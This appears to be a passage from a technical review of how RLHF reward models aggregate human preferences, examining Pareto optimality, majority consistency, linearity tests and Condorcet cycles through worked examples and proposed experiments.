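The counterexample that Ge and colleagues give works this way. In a version with round numbers, a, b and c have features (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0). Each has a near-copy: a′ at (1.99, 1), b′ at (0.99, 1) and c′ at (−0.01, 0.02). Two labelers have weights (1, 1) and rank the responses a, a′, b, b′, c′, c. The third has weights (−1, 0) and ranks them c′, c, b′, b, a′, a. They disagree about every pair except c′ and c, where all three prefer c′. The Bradley-Terry fit has weights of about (0.46, 0.02), so c′ scores −0.004 and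 c scores 0. (In the published proof, c′ has slightly different coordinates, and the weights given for the majority would rank c above c′. Other weights produce the required ranking, so the theorem stands.)

Nobody loses much if the model gives c instead of c′, since everyone values them almost equally. But a linear reward applies the same weights to responses that no one has compared. A new response with features (1, −2) would score 0.41 above c, although each of the three labelers values it 1 below c. Tuning would favour a response that all of them consider clearly worse. For this reason, Hollender and Kraiczy extend Pareto optimality from the compared responses to every direction in the feature space.

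### What majorities leave out

One possible remedy is to count only the majority's choice on each pair. Ge and colleagues prove that a linear fit to these choices satisfies pairwise majority consistency. They also prove that any linear rule that uses only these choices sometimes violates Pareto optimality.

A small example, new here but based on the same idea as their proof, shows why. Suppose four responses, s1 to s4, each excel on a different feature, and a fifth response, m, has the average of their features. Three labelers have s1, s2 and s3 as their favourites, and each ranks m second and the remaining responses in numerical order. Response m beats every other response by at least two votes to one, but a linear reward gives m the average of the other four scores, so it can never put m first.

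If the rule places s4 above m, it contradicts all three labelers. Placing s1 above m would not contradict all three in this group. But if their favourites were s2, s3 and s4 instead, every pairwise majority would be the same, and all three would prefer m to s1. Similar groups exist for s2 and s3, so whichever response the rule places above m, there is a group with these same majorities in which all three labelers prefer m to that response.

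Ge and colleagues' solution is a rule called Leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality. It gives each response a Copeland score, which is the number of majority contests the response wins, and fills the ranking from the top. For each position, it considers the remaining responses that a linear reward could put there while keeping the positions already filled and every unanimous preference, and picks the one with the highest score. In the original group, the scores are 4 for m, 3 for s1, 2 for s2, 1 for s3 and 0 for s4. Since m can't come first, s1 does. Response m can come second, so the full ranking is s1, m, s2, s3, s4.

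Checking whether a response can take a position means looking for weights that score each required winner at least 1 higher than the corresponding loser. This is a linear program, which computers solve quickly. Requiring a margin of 1 excludes no rankings, since multiplying the weights by a positive constant can enlarge a smaller margin without changing the ranking. The number of linear programs grows with the square of the number of responses.

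The rule satisfies Pareto optimality and pairwise majority consistency. It also puts a response first if more than half of the labelers do, and a winning response stays first if a labeler moves it up. These guarantees require each labeler's ranking to fit some linear reward. Any one labeler's weights then satisfy all the unanimous preferences, so at least one solution exists. If labelers care about something the features don't capture, the unanimous preferences may be impossible to satisfy together.

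Labelers do not have to submit full rankings, because the rule needs only the majority's choice on each pair and a list of the unanimous pairs, which Ge and colleagues suggest estimating by sampling. They also suggest fitting weights to each labeler's answers and deriving the rankings from those weights, but with 50 comparisons per person and hundreds of features, most of each derived ranking would be guesswork. The rule also determines only an order, not the sizes of the rewards. Many weight vectors produce the same order, and the tuned policy depends on which one the developers use.

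### Richer models and more even data

The unanimity failure comes from restricted rewards, but making the reward model more flexible does not necessarily prevent it. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that polynomial rewards of any fixed degree can still violate both axioms, even with two features and three labelers. Their construction uses enough well-separated responses to determine the polynomial completely, then adds a near-copy of one of them. It needs D(D + 1) + 2 responses for degree D, which is 4 for a linear reward and 112 for degree 10.

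Hollender and Kraiczy prove a similar result for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, but only for unanimity and only when the network's parameters have a suitable upper limit. The construction uses 27 responses for a width of 2 and about 1.5 million for a width of 100. Smaller counterexamples may exist, but these sizes suggest that a wider network may need a larger and more contrived dataset before it fails. They conjecture that the result extends to deeper networks and to transformers, which would include the reward models that developers use.

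*Regularization in the Axiomatic Approach to Learning from Human Preferences*, a paper at ICML 2026, proves that the Borda rule behind standard RLHF still fails key axioms when developers add a penalty to keep the tuned policy close to the starting model. The penalty does improve the guarantees of methods based on the von Neumann winner, a lottery over responses that beats or ties with any single response.

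Changing the data works better for unanimity. Hollender and Kraiczy return to linear rewards and assume that feature differences all have the same length and point in every direction equally often. If at least two labelers' weights point in different directions, the fit satisfies Pareto optimality in every direction, including for responses that no one has compared. By symmetry, each labeler's loss for fitted weights of a given length depends only on the angle between those weights and the labeler's own. If the fit contradicted a unanimous preference, turning the weights in the preferred direction would reduce their angle to every labeler's weights. This would lower every labeler's loss, so the original weights could not have been the best.

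An even spread of directions is not enough by itself. Hollender and Kraiczy give a counterexample with two groups of labelers in which differences are slightly longer in some directions than in others.

Setting the derivative of the Bradley-Terry loss to zero shows that the ideal fit's weights point along the average of the labelers' weight vectors, each scaled to length 1. A change that every labeler prefers therefore raises the fitted score, but a change that only a majority prefers can lower it. Suppose 60% of labelers have weights (1, 0) and 40% have (0, 1), so the fit points along (0.6, 0.4). The majority prefers a change of (1, −2) in the response, but this change lowers the fitted score because 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2 is negative.

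Hollender and Kraiczy prove that majority consistency can fail in this ideal setting for a wide class of losses, and they question whether it is desirable there. Majority consistency would require the reward to follow (1, 0) completely when 51% of labelers hold that view and to switch completely to (0, 1) when 49% do, while many developers would prefer a compromise.

The same calculation applies if the differences follow a normal distribution with any covariance matrix Σ. The fit then points along the average of θ_i/√(θ_iᵀΣθ_i), where θ_i is labeler i's weight vector, and it still respects every unanimous preference. Data can therefore be very uneven without causing the failure, which requires a more irregular pattern, such as tight clusters of near-copies separated by large gaps. Hollender and Kraiczy suggest looking for imbalance with principal component analysis, which finds the directions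 in which data vary most. But this method depends only on the covariance matrix, so it can't distinguish a harmless elongated normal distribution from harmful clusters with the same covariance.

### When each pair has one labeler

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, ask why RLHF works well in practice if it fails such basic axioms. They answer that usually no more than one labeler judges each pair, and they prove that the fitted reward model then satisfies pairwise majority consistency. If the data contain every pair once, each label is the majority judgment for its pair, so a response's total wins equal its Copeland score. An unrestricted fit ranks responses by total wins, so it reproduces the majority ranking if there is one.

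However, each pair here has only one labeler, so that person's choice counts as the majority. Suppose 60% of the population prefers a to b, 60% prefers b to c and 60% prefers a to c, and a different random person labels each pair. All three labels match the population's majorities only 22% of the time, and they form a Condorcet cycle 24% of the time. The theorem guarantees that the reward respects the recorded labels, which may differ from what most people prefer.

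Pareto optimality also means something different when each pair has only one label. Xiao and colleagues define it as ranking a pair the way the existing comparisons do whenever they all agree. A single label always meets that condition, so the reward model would have to reproduce every label in the dataset, including the mistakes. No reward can do this if the labels contain a cycle.

Some well-known datasets have one labeler per pair of responses. When OpenAI built InstructGPT, a labeler typically ranked four to nine responses to a prompt. A reward model fitted to those responses can reproduce a consistent ranking, but it is one person's ranking. PRISM participants likewise judged responses in their own conversations. In other datasets, such as PluriHarms and the one Chua and colleagues collected, several people judge each item.

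The assumption may hold for a dataset but fail when a reward model is fitted to it. A reward model scores responses through their features, and *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* points out that those features determine which responses can receive different scores. Suppose one labeler prefers a medical answer with a warning to one without, and another prefers a legal answer without a warning to one with it. If the responses in each pair differ only in a feature that represents warnings, a linear reward model treats the two pairs as one pair with conflicting labels. A dataset with one label per pair can therefore contain many effective disagreements of the kind the theorem excludes.

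To check how common this is, researchers can match each comparison with other labelers' comparisons that have feature differences in nearly the same direction, then count how often the labels conflict. If conflicts are frequent, the one-labeler assumption poorly describes the reward model's training data.

When several people judge the same pair, Xiao and colleagues recommend replacing their labels with the majority's choice. This guarantees the majority axioms for unrestricted rewards. For linear rewards, it still guarantees pairwise majority consistency, but the example with the average response m shows that it can't also guarantee Pareto optimality.

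### Counting inversions and reweighting the data

*What Voting Rules Actually Do* (Caiata, Armstrong and Larson, 2025) measures how often voting rules violate axioms in elections that choose committees. It uses real human rankings as well as preferences from distributions ranging from identical voters to completely random ones. Violation rates depended heavily on the distribution, so a test of reward models should use several datasets. In particular, rates measured on deliberation data may not carry over to chatbot comparisons.

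The test needs pairs that several people have judged. Three labelers are too few, because they often agree by chance. If the population splits 60 to 40 on a pair, three random labelers agree 28% of the time, and in 23% of those cases they all side with the minority. A reward model that ranks a pair against three unanimous labelers may therefore still match the population's majority. At the same split, only 1.7% of unanimous results from ten labelers would favour the minority.

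Hollender and Kraiczy suggest treating principles such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness as the voters, with a person or a language model judging each pair by each principle. This removes the problem, because three principles can be the whole electorate rather than a sample of a larger one. A test on such data would show whether the reward model respects unanimity and majorities among principles, but not among people.

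Researchers would use a frozen network to turn responses into features, then fit a linear Bradley-Terry reward to part of the data. They would record the length and direction of every feature difference and count the unanimous pairs that the fit inverts, in the training data and in held-out pairs. If the theorem's mechanism is at work, inversions in the training data should occur mainly on short differences in uncommon directions. Inversions on long differences among the held-out pairs matter most, because labelers have more to lose there. Very short differences provide little evidence, since under the Bradley-Terry model a labeler whose rewards for two responses differ by 0.01 picks the better one only 50.2% of the time.

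A linear program can then check whether any linear reward satisfies all the unanimous preferences. If none does, the labelers' preferences can't all be linear in these features, and reweighting can't remove every inversion. Thomas Cover showed that some linear reward will fit random labels on 2d pairs half the time, where d is the number of features. With 768 features, the check is therefore informative only with well over 1,536 unanimous pairs.

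Next, they would change the data in two steps and repeat the count after each. The first step divides every feature difference by its length before fitting. This does not change what a linear labeler prefers, but it gives short differences the same influence as long ones. In the example with six responses, it changes the fitted weights from (0.46, 0.02) to about (0.4, 1.1), and c′ moves ahead of c. With real labelers it also amplifies noise, because pairs of nearly identical responses get as much weight as pairs people have firm views about.

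The second step is to give more weight to comparisons in uncommon directions. This is infeasible in 768 dimensions with any realistic dataset, so researchers would have to work with a few dozen of the main directions. The weighting can also make the fit much less precise. If 1% of 100,000 comparisons carry half the total weight, the fit is about as noisy as one based on 4,000 equally weighted comparisons. Hollender and Kraiczy note that some datasets may need new comparisons, but they do not say how many would be enough.

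A control would help separate the effect of irregular data from sampling error. Researchers would estimate each labeler's weights and simulate the labelers' answers twice, once on the real feature differences and once on random differences drawn from a normal distribution with the same covariance. By the calculation above, the second simulation should produce no inversions when data are plentiful, so any that appear would be due to sampling error. Any additional inversions in the first simulation would be due to the clusters and gaps in the real data.

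Detecting a fall in the inversion rate from 2% to 1%, at 5% significance and 80% power, would require about 2,300 unanimous pairs in each of two separate samples. Comparing the two fits on the same pairs would usually require fewer. If reweighting lowers the rate without reducing accuracy on other held-back comparisons, developers could adopt it and keep the Bradley-Terry loss. If the rate before reweighting is no higher than in the control, the dataset doesn't produce the failure that the unanimity theorem describes.

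## Testing whether rewards are linear in the features

Reweighting the comparisons can correct a linear fit only if some linear reward matches people's preferences. There may be no such reward, either because a labeler's own reward is not linear in the features or because the labelers' rewards are all linear but their majorities form a ranking that no linear reward can produce. The guarantees for the median rule and for the rule that Ge and colleagues propose both assume that a linear reward fits each labeler, but neither assumes that one fits the majorities.

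### What a linear reward rules out

Suppose that responses a, b and c differ only in length, a feature with values 0, 1 and 2 respectively. A linear reward multiplies this feature by one weight. A positive weight gives the ranking c, b, a, and a negative weight gives a, b, c. The other four possible rankings put b first or last, and no linear reward produces them. A linear reward therefore cannot represent a labeler who likes medium-length answers best.

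Adding the square of the length as a second feature solves this problem. The responses then have features (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 4), and the weights (2.5, −1) give them rewards of 0, 1.5 and 1, which puts b first. Whether a reward is linear therefore depends on which features are used. Four responses have 24 possible rankings. If their features are in general position (free of accidental alignments), a linear reward can produce 2 rankings with one feature, 12 with two and all 24 with three. Developers could keep adding features until a linear reward fits, but richer features can also expose more majority cycles, according to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*.

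A test on a group doesn't settle whether its members have linear rewards. If one labeler values a, b and c at 0, 3 and 2, and another values them at 0, −1 and 2, neither reward is linear in length, but their average of 0, 1 and 2 is. The earlier example with the average response m shows that labelers with linear rewards can also produce a majority ranking that no linear reward matches.

### Measuring the departure with slack

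In *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy measure how far a group's majority preferences are from any linear reward. They give each response c its own adjustment ε_c, which they call slack:

r(c) = ⟨θ, φ(c)⟩ + ε_c.

A linear program then finds the weights and slacks that minimize the total slack, Σ|ε_c|. Each weight must lie between −1 and 1, and when a majority prefers one response to another, the preferred response must score higher by at least a fixed margin η.

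If the majorities form a cycle, these conditions contradict each other, so Nasipuri and colleagues drop some of them. They order the responses by the number of majority contests each loses, fewest first, and ignore any majority preference that contradicts this order. They never drop a unanimous preference, because if everyone prefers a to b, then a wins every contest that b wins and also beats b, so a comes earlier in the order.

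In the length example, a majority ranking of b, c, a requires some slack. With a margin of 0.001, the solution with the least total slack sets θ to 0.0005 and b's slack to 0.0015, so that a, b and c score 0, 0.002 and 0.001. The weight is almost zero, and most of b's score comes from slack. With a weight of exactly zero, the total slack would be 0.002, so using the feature reduces it by only a quarter.

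The total slack therefore means little unless it is compared to the margin η. Nasipuri and colleagues prove that for m responses the program never needs more than η⌊m²/4⌋ of total slack, which is the amount a complete ranking takes when all the weights are zero. They point out that the total stays below a constant if η shrinks in proportion to 1/m². But that bound comes from choosing a small margin, and it would hold for completely random preferences too.

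With slack included, the rewards satisfy Pareto optimality and pairwise majority consistency for any labelers and any features. The program always has a solution, unlike the rule that Ge and colleagues propose. However, only the compared responses have a slack, so developers have to score new responses with θ alone, and the θ that minimises slack can be a poor one. In one example, four responses have a single feature with the values −3, −2, −1 and 60, and the only labeler ranks them −1, −2, 60, −3 from best to worst. Minimising slack gives a slightly negative weight, which without slack inverts four of the six pairs, while a positive weight would invert only two.

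Nasipuri and colleagues therefore write a second program that also penalises θ for each pair it fails to separate by the margin, in proportion to the shortfall. Counting inversions exactly would require whole-number variables, which make the problem much slower to solve. A parameter λ sets the size of the penalty. With λ at 30, the second program finds the positive weight in the example, and total slack rises from 3.03 to 4.95.

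### Proving that no linear reward exists

Slack can be nonzero even when a linear reward fits the preferences. Suppose one feature has the value 0.005 for a and 0 for b, everyone prefers a, and the margin is 0.01. Any positive weight ranks the two correctly, but even the largest permitted weight, 1, separates them by only 0.005, so the program has to add slack.

Nasipuri and colleagues define κ as the largest margin that a linear reward with weights between −1 and 1 can achieve on every constrained pair at once. If a linear reward can produce the required ranking, κ is positive. The slack is zero exactly when η is at most κ. Researchers can compute κ directly with another linear program, and it is a better test than the slack of whether a linear reward can produce the ranking.

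There is also a certificate that no linear reward exists. It consists of non-negative numbers μ, one for each constrained pair and not all zero, for which

Σ μ · (φ(preferred response) − φ(other response)) = 0.

If a linear reward ranked every pair correctly, multiplying each difference in reward by its weight μ and adding up the results would give a positive total. But the total is the inner product of θ with a vector of zeros, so it must be zero. By Gordan's theorem, a result on linear inequalities, such weights exist whenever no linear reward ranks every pair correctly. For the ranking b, c, a in the length example, "b over c" and "b over a" can each have a weight of 1, because the differences in length, −1 and 1, add up to zero. The length of b is midway between the other two, so a linear reward can't rank b above both.

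A certificate is conclusive about the recorded preferences but not about the rewards behind them, because labelers make mistakes. If five labelers each have a 60% chance of picking the better of two responses, their majority picks the worse one 32% of the time. A few such errors can produce a certificate even if everyone's reward is linear.

### The experiment on deliberation data

Nasipuri and colleagues tested their programs on data from the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind project on finding common ground in group discussions. The data contain 2,710 small elections. In each, five people ranked four statements that a language model had written on a question of public debate. For each trial, the researchers drew 500 questions at random, with 2,000 statements in total, and used a standard text-embedding model to turn each question and statement into 768 features. The same set of weights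 had to apply to all 500 questions.

The linear Bradley-Terry fit inverted 17.51% of the constrained pairs, including 2.24% of the unanimous pairs and 22.71% of the other majority pairs. The second program inverted 1.39% overall, including 0.44% of the unanimous pairs and 1.72% of the others. The first program did nearly as well, at 1.59% overall. The reported 16.12% reduction is the drop in percentage points from 17.51% to 1.39%, which is a relative reduction of 92%. These rates imply that about a quarter of the constrained pairs were unanimous, so the Bradley-Terry fit inverted at most about 17 unanimous pairs per trial and the second program about three.

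All these figures count inversions on the same pairs that the methods fitted. Nasipuri and colleagues report no results on held-out questions or statements.

The comparison also favours the programs because it scores each method on something close to what the programs minimise. Bradley-Terry fitting weighs individual votes, so a pair that splits three to two has little influence, while the programs treat that pair the same as a unanimous one. Further runs first used principal component analysis to reduce the number of features. The table shows several of these runs, with all 768 features in the last row.

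| Questions | Features | Features per question | All pairs inverted: second program | All pairs inverted: Bradley-Terry | Unanimous pairs inverted: second program | Unanimous pairs inverted: Bradley-Terry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 | 0.25 | 28.0% | 31.3% | 13.7% | 14.9% |
| 100 | 50 | 0.5 | 22.8% | 28.0% | 10.0% | 11.1% |
| 500 | 250 | 0.5 | 20.6% | 23.9% | 8.0% | 6.3% |
| 100 | 100 | 1 | 14.5% | 23.4% | 5.9% | 5.7% |
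| 500 | 500 | 1 | 13.3% | 20.5% | 5.1% | 3.3% |
| 500 | 768 | 1.54 | 1.4% | 17.5% | 0.4% | 2.2% |

With 250 or 500 features and 500 questions, the Bradley-Terry fit inverts fewer unanimous pairs than the program designed to preserve their order. The program inverts fewer only with all 768 features.

### How much a good fit can show

A test of linearity can't detect a nonlinear reward when there are too few responses relative to the number of features. Nasipuri and colleagues prove that a linear reward can produce any ranking of the responses if there are at most d + 1 of them, where d is the number of features, and the features are in general position. In one of their simulations, with six responses and five features, their programs inverted no pairs even when the simulated labelers' rankings were completely random.

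The Habermas Machine experiment is larger, with four statements for each of 500 questions. The reward only has to rank statements within each question, and four statements have three independent feature differences, so the 2,000 statements give 1,500 differences, against 768 features. If the differences were linearly independent, a linear reward could perfectly fit any rankings for up to 256 questions. With 500 questions a perfect fit is not guaranteed, so the test can reject a linear reward.

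A linear reward can still come close to passing this test on meaningless data. A new calculation, similar to Thomas Cover's count for random labels, shows that a linear reward has an even chance of perfectly fitting random rankings of four responses when there are 1/2 + 2/3 + 3/4, or about 1.92, features per question. With 768 features, that is about 400 questions. A linear reward could therefore match random rankings on 400 of the 500 questions and do no better than chance on the other 100, inverting about 10% of all pairs. The best possible fit would invert fewer, but nobody has measured how many. Without that number, the 1.39% figure is not evidence that the group's preferences are linear.

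The pattern in the table looks a lot like memorisation, because the error depends heavily on the ratio of features to questions. At 0.5 features per question, the second program inverts 22.8% of pairs with 100 questions and 20.6% with 500. At one feature per question, it inverts 14.5% and 13.3%. If a few features captured what people care about, the error should be low with few features and should depend less on this ratio. Going from 500 to 768 features also lowers the inversion rate by 12 percentage points, although the statements vary least in the added directions.

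Unanimous pairs have much lower inversion rates than other pairs, which hints at some real signal. But unanimous pairs often consist of a question's most and least popular statements, and an approximate fit to any ranking tends to order such pairs correctly.

### Evidence about individual labelers

Personalized reward models, which fit a separate reward to each person, give more direct evidence about individuals. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, model each person's reward as a linear combination of shared features, but they learn the features from the labelers' comparisons. With enough learned features, linearity is no longer a restriction. For example, the rewards of 20 people are always linear in 20 features if each feature is one person's reward. The incentive theorem also requires features that are fixed in advance,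 so it does not rule out that a labeler could gain by influencing features learned from labelers' answers.

*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) uses fixed features, the 4,096 numbers that an existing reward model computes for each response just before its final score. It learns a few shared reward directions and gives each person non-negative weights on them that add up to 1. Its reported accuracy is 71.0% on held-out PRISM comparisons from people who were not in the training data. A single linear reward for everyone reached 61.0%, and two methods that apply nonlinear networks to the same features, VPL and PAL, reached 58.2% and 59.0%.

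These figures are unreliable. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, found that the LoRe code stored the preferred response as ordinary text and the rejected one as a list. Every rejected response therefore reached the model with brackets and quotation marks around it, and a model could identify the preferred response from the punctuation. After they fixed the bug, LoRe's held-out accuracy fell from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the original reward model. LoRe's developers confirmed in correspondence that the bug had affected the published results. Even without the bug, the comparison would be weak evidence about linearity, because VPL and PAL differ from LoRe in several other ways.

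#### Do people differ in a way that linear rewards can capture?

Eldagla and colleagues split each person's weights into a shared part and a personal deviation. They fitted this model to PRISM and to Community Alignment, a large multi-country dataset that records who made each choice. From Community Alignment they used data from 200 people, with a median of 225 comparisons each.

The shared part raised held-out accuracy on Community Alignment from 64% for the original reward model to 67%. Removing the personal part changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points, whether people could differ in one direction or in as many as 20. Restricting the analysis to people with at least 250 comparisons didn't help, and neither did dropping the penalty on personal deviations. For 60 people outside the training data, fitting a personal deviation to five of each person's comparisons lowered accuracy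 by 1.2 percentage points on average, and fitting it to 50 still gave no improvement.

The method can find personal differences when they are large. Eldagla and colleagues built 60 artificial labelers with known linear rewards. Weights fitted to each labeler predicted that labeler's choices 91% of the time, compared with 52% for a single set of weights shared by all labelers. They also altered the PRISM features so that half of the labelers wanted more of some quality and the other half wanted less. With about 15 comparisons per person, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. Many weaker differences would be much harder to detect than this single, strong division, and Eldagla and colleagues say their result does not rule them out.

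The absence of a personal effect has at least three possible explanations: people may differ little on these comparisons, they may differ in ways that are not linear in these features, or 225 comparisons may be too few. The features may be partly responsible, because they come from a reward model trained to predict one score for everyone, and such training does little to preserve information about how people's preferences differ. Eldagla and colleagues found that the feature directions for 11 named qualities, including helpfulness, safety and creativity, overlapped so much that they amounted to about 3.5 independent dimensions. The directions for "safety" and "values" were almost identical, so a linear reward could hardly represent someone who cared about one and not the other.

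Eldagla and colleagues split 941 people into two random halves and fitted shared weights to each. The two fits' scores for responses had a correlation of 0.92, but the cosine between their weight vectors was only 0.37. When features overlap, many different weights give nearly the same rewards. The median rule works on the weights themselves, so two equally good panels could give it quite different inputs.

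#### Linear and nonlinear models on the same features

Few studies compare linear and nonlinear models under equal conditions. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) reports that a nonlinear model that takes a language model's internal states as input picked the preferred reply in 64.7% of 8,552 test pairs, about three points more than linear models. But the linear and nonlinear models also differed in training data, test pairs and limits on text length, and these differences may explain the whole gap.

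A poor choice of features can also limit a flexible model. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, predicted which texts people had rewarded in seven fields, including mathematics, law and journalism. In every field, neural networks that read the full text did better than those that received only scores on a list of describable qualities. Both kinds of network were nonlinear, so the gap probably reflects what the list left out.

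### A test that could fail

The Habermas Machine data allow a quick check of the group claim. Researchers could fit the weights on 400 questions and count inversions on the other 100, which would measure how much of the group's ranking a linear reward captures. They could also shuffle each question's majority ranking at random, refit the weights and count inversions on the fitted pairs. If the inversion rate were still near 1.39%, the published fit would be memorisation.

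Testing linearity for individuals requires far more comparisons per person than PRISM or Community Alignment contains. The data on summaries of Reddit posts that Bose and colleagues used is suitable, because 40 workers made an average of about 4,000 comparisons each. Researchers could reserve a quarter of each worker's comparisons for testing, and divide the data by post so that no summary appears in both the training and test sets.

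For each worker, they would fit two Bradley-Terry models to the same frozen features. The first has a linear reward. The second adds the output of a small neural network to the linear reward, with a separate penalty that can shrink the network's contribution to zero. They would choose the penalties using a separate validation set. Because the second model includes the first as a special case, it should do worse than the first only if it overfits.

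The number of features has to be modest because, by the earlier formula, the typical error of a Bradley-Terry fit is at least 2√(d/n). With 3,000 training comparisons, this bound is about 1 for 768 features, which is as large as a fairly clear preference, and 0.26 for 50 features. Researchers could choose the 50 features by principal component analysis of the summaries, without looking at the labels, and repeat the test with 20 and 200 features.

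They would also need four controls:

- **Simulated linear workers.** Answers generated from the fitted linear rewards show how often the nonlinear model wins by chance when linearity is true.
- **Simulated nonlinear workers.** Answers from people who prefer medium-length summaries, for example, show whether the test would notice.
- **Shuffled winners.** If researchers pick each pair's winner at random, held-out accuracy should fall to 50%.
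- **Shuffled workers.** If researchers assign comparisons to the wrong people, accuracy should fall by the amount that personal weights contribute.

Winners must be shuffled before any processing of the text. Eldagla and colleagues flipped labels after computing the features and got the expected 50% accuracy. Flipping at that stage would also have given 50% on the faulty LoRe data, because it breaks the link between the punctuation and the label. If the faulty code had received randomly chosen winners, it would have put brackets around the responses randomly labeled as losers, and accuracy near 98% on random labels would have exposed the bug.

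Suppose exactly one of the two models is right on 15% of held-out pairs. With 1,000 held-out pairs from one worker, a test at the 5% level with 80% power can detect a difference of 3.4 percentage points between the models' accuracies. Pooling the 40 workers' pairs makes an average difference of about 0.5 points detectable, if the pairs are roughly independent. The test can therefore show whether nonlinearity matters for the typical worker, but it can identify only the most nonlinear individuals.

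Equal accuracy can also mean that both models lack the same information. Showing workers some pairs twice would give a limit on how accurate any model could be. If a worker gives the same answer both times for a fraction R of the pairs, no model can predict their choices with an accuracy above (1 + √(2R − 1))/2, which is 80% when R is 68%. If both models reached only 65% for such a worker, the features would probably be missing information that a more flexible reward on the same features could not supply. Researchers should therefore run the test on several embeddings, including ones from a general-purpose text model and from both the earlier layers and the last layer of a reward model. If the linear model matches the more flexible one on one embedding but is less accurate on another, the theorems' assumption is reasonable only for the first.

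Held-out pairs resemble the training pairs, but a tuned policy may produce responses that do not. For example, a labeler who likes 300-word answers best will favour the longer response in every pair where both are under 250 words. A linear reward fitted to these pairs predicts every choice, but it gives its highest score to the longest answer the model can write. The median rule pushes each feature to the end of its range, so it relies on linearity where the comparisons provide the least support. Researchers could test this by training both models on pairs from the middle of a feature's range and comparing their accuracy on pairs from the ends.

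## Testing whether any single score can represent a population

A flexible reward model can score 300-word answers higher than both shorter and longer ones, which a reward that is linear in length cannot do. But it gives each response a single number, so its scores always form a ranking. If a population's majority preferences form a Condorcet cycle, no reward model can reproduce all of them.

Suppose a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each with probability 2/3. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds that a beats b, ln(P/(1 − P)), equal r(a) − r(b). Once around the cycle, these differences must cancel:

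(r(a) − r(b)) + (r(b) − r(c)) + (r(c) − r(a)) = 0.

The observed log-odds are ln 2 for each pair, so their sum is 3 ln 2, or about 2.08. As in the earlier example of a cycle, the best fit is equal rewards, which predict an even split on every pair.

If every labeler has a consistent ranking, a cycle with three equal majorities can't have majorities larger than two-thirds. Any one ranking agrees with at most two of the three preferences in the cycle, so the three shares add up to at most 2. Researchers who look for cycles should therefore expect fairly narrow majorities.

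The log-odds around a loop can also fail to sum to zero when the majority preferences contain no cycle. Suppose half the labelers click at random and the other half assign rewards of 6, 3 and 0 to a, b and c. Then a beats b 73% of the time, b beats c 73%, and a beats c 75%. The log-odds around the loop add up to 0.86, so no Bradley-Terry reward matches the shares exactly. But any reward that ranks a above b above c gets every majority right.

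### When cycles become almost certain

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that, if there are no ties, some reward ranks every pair as the majority does exactly when the majority's preferences contain no cycle. They also prove that whenever there is a longer cycle, there is a cycle of three, so researchers need to check only triples. For example, suppose a beats b, b beats c, c beats d and d beats a. If c beats a, then a, b and c form a cycle, and if a beats c, then a, c and d do.

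Their impossibility result concerns at least three labelers who each draw a ranking of n responses independently. If all rankings are equally likely, the probability of at least one cycle is at least

1 − c₁ · exp(−c₂ · n),

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants.

In the proof for three labelers, each labeler has one of six possible rankings of three responses, and 12 of the 216 combinations produce a cycle, a probability of 1/18. Liu and colleagues divide the n responses into separate groups of three. The groups are independent, so the chance that none contains a cycle is (17/18)^⌊n/3⌋. The probability of a cycle is therefore at least about 44% with 30 responses and 90% with 120.

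In this theorem, the number of responses grows. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, by Dong, Yu and Poupart, mistakenly says that the number of labelers does. With three responses and random rankings, the probability of a cycle rises only from 5.6% with three labelers to 8.8% as the number of labelers approaches infinity.

Cycles can be uncommon even when there is a high chance of at least one. With three labelers, the expected share of response triples that form a cycle is 1/18, whether there are three responses or 3,000. *Beyond Arrow* (2026), which treats performance metrics as voters and language models as candidates, illustrates the difference. It reports cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects of MMLU, a knowledge test, but it counts a subject if any three of six metrics produce a cycle among any three models.

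### Random rankings and shared tastes

In social choice theory, impartial culture is the assumption that all rankings are equally likely. Under this assumption, the population splits evenly on every pair, so it has no majority preference for a reward to misrepresent. Cycles appear because a small panel leans one way or the other on each pair by chance, and a different panel would have different cycles.

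Liu and colleagues extend the result to the Luce model, in which some responses can be better than others. Each response has a positive weight λ. A labeler builds a ranking from the top, choosing each next response with a probability proportional to its weight among those left. A labeler therefore ranks a above b with probability λ_a/(λ_a + λ_b), which is the Bradley-Terry model with a reward of ln λ, so a single score represents this population perfectly. Cycles in this model also come from small panels, and they disappear as the number of labelers grows if the weights all differ.

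The bound for the Luce model is also very loose. For any number of labelers m other than four, the proof gives a probability of at least

1 − exp(−(A²/(6B²))^m · (n − 2)/3),

where A and B are the smallest and largest weights allowed. If B is twice A, the best response beats the worst two times in three. With three labelers, the bound then guarantees a 90% chance of a cycle only at about 95,000 responses, and with 11 labelers it takes about 10¹⁶. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that labelers typically rank only a few responses.

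They also ran a simulation that does not depend on small panels, drawing the population shares of the six possible rankings of three responses at random. About 6% of the draws produced a cycle. But random shares still leave out any general tendency for people to agree.

Partial agreement makes cycles much rarer. If half the labelers share one ranking and the other half rank at random, a random panel of three produces a cycle on 2.8% of triples, and a random panel of 101 on fewer than one in a million. Cycles are impossible if the responses can be ordered along one dimension, such as length, and each labeler likes a response less the further it is from their ideal. Duncan Black showed this in 1948 for an odd number of voters.

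In a large population, a cycle requires a particular pattern of disagreement. For example, three groups of similar size might care most about accuracy, brevity and warmth respectively, and rank three responses in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) proposes, as a hypothesis about labelers rather than a measurement, that human preferences combine a general ranking by quality with such cycles. It compares these preferences to the board game Stratego, in which a marshal beats a miner, a miner beats a mine and a mine beats a marshal.

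### Features that hide or reveal disagreement

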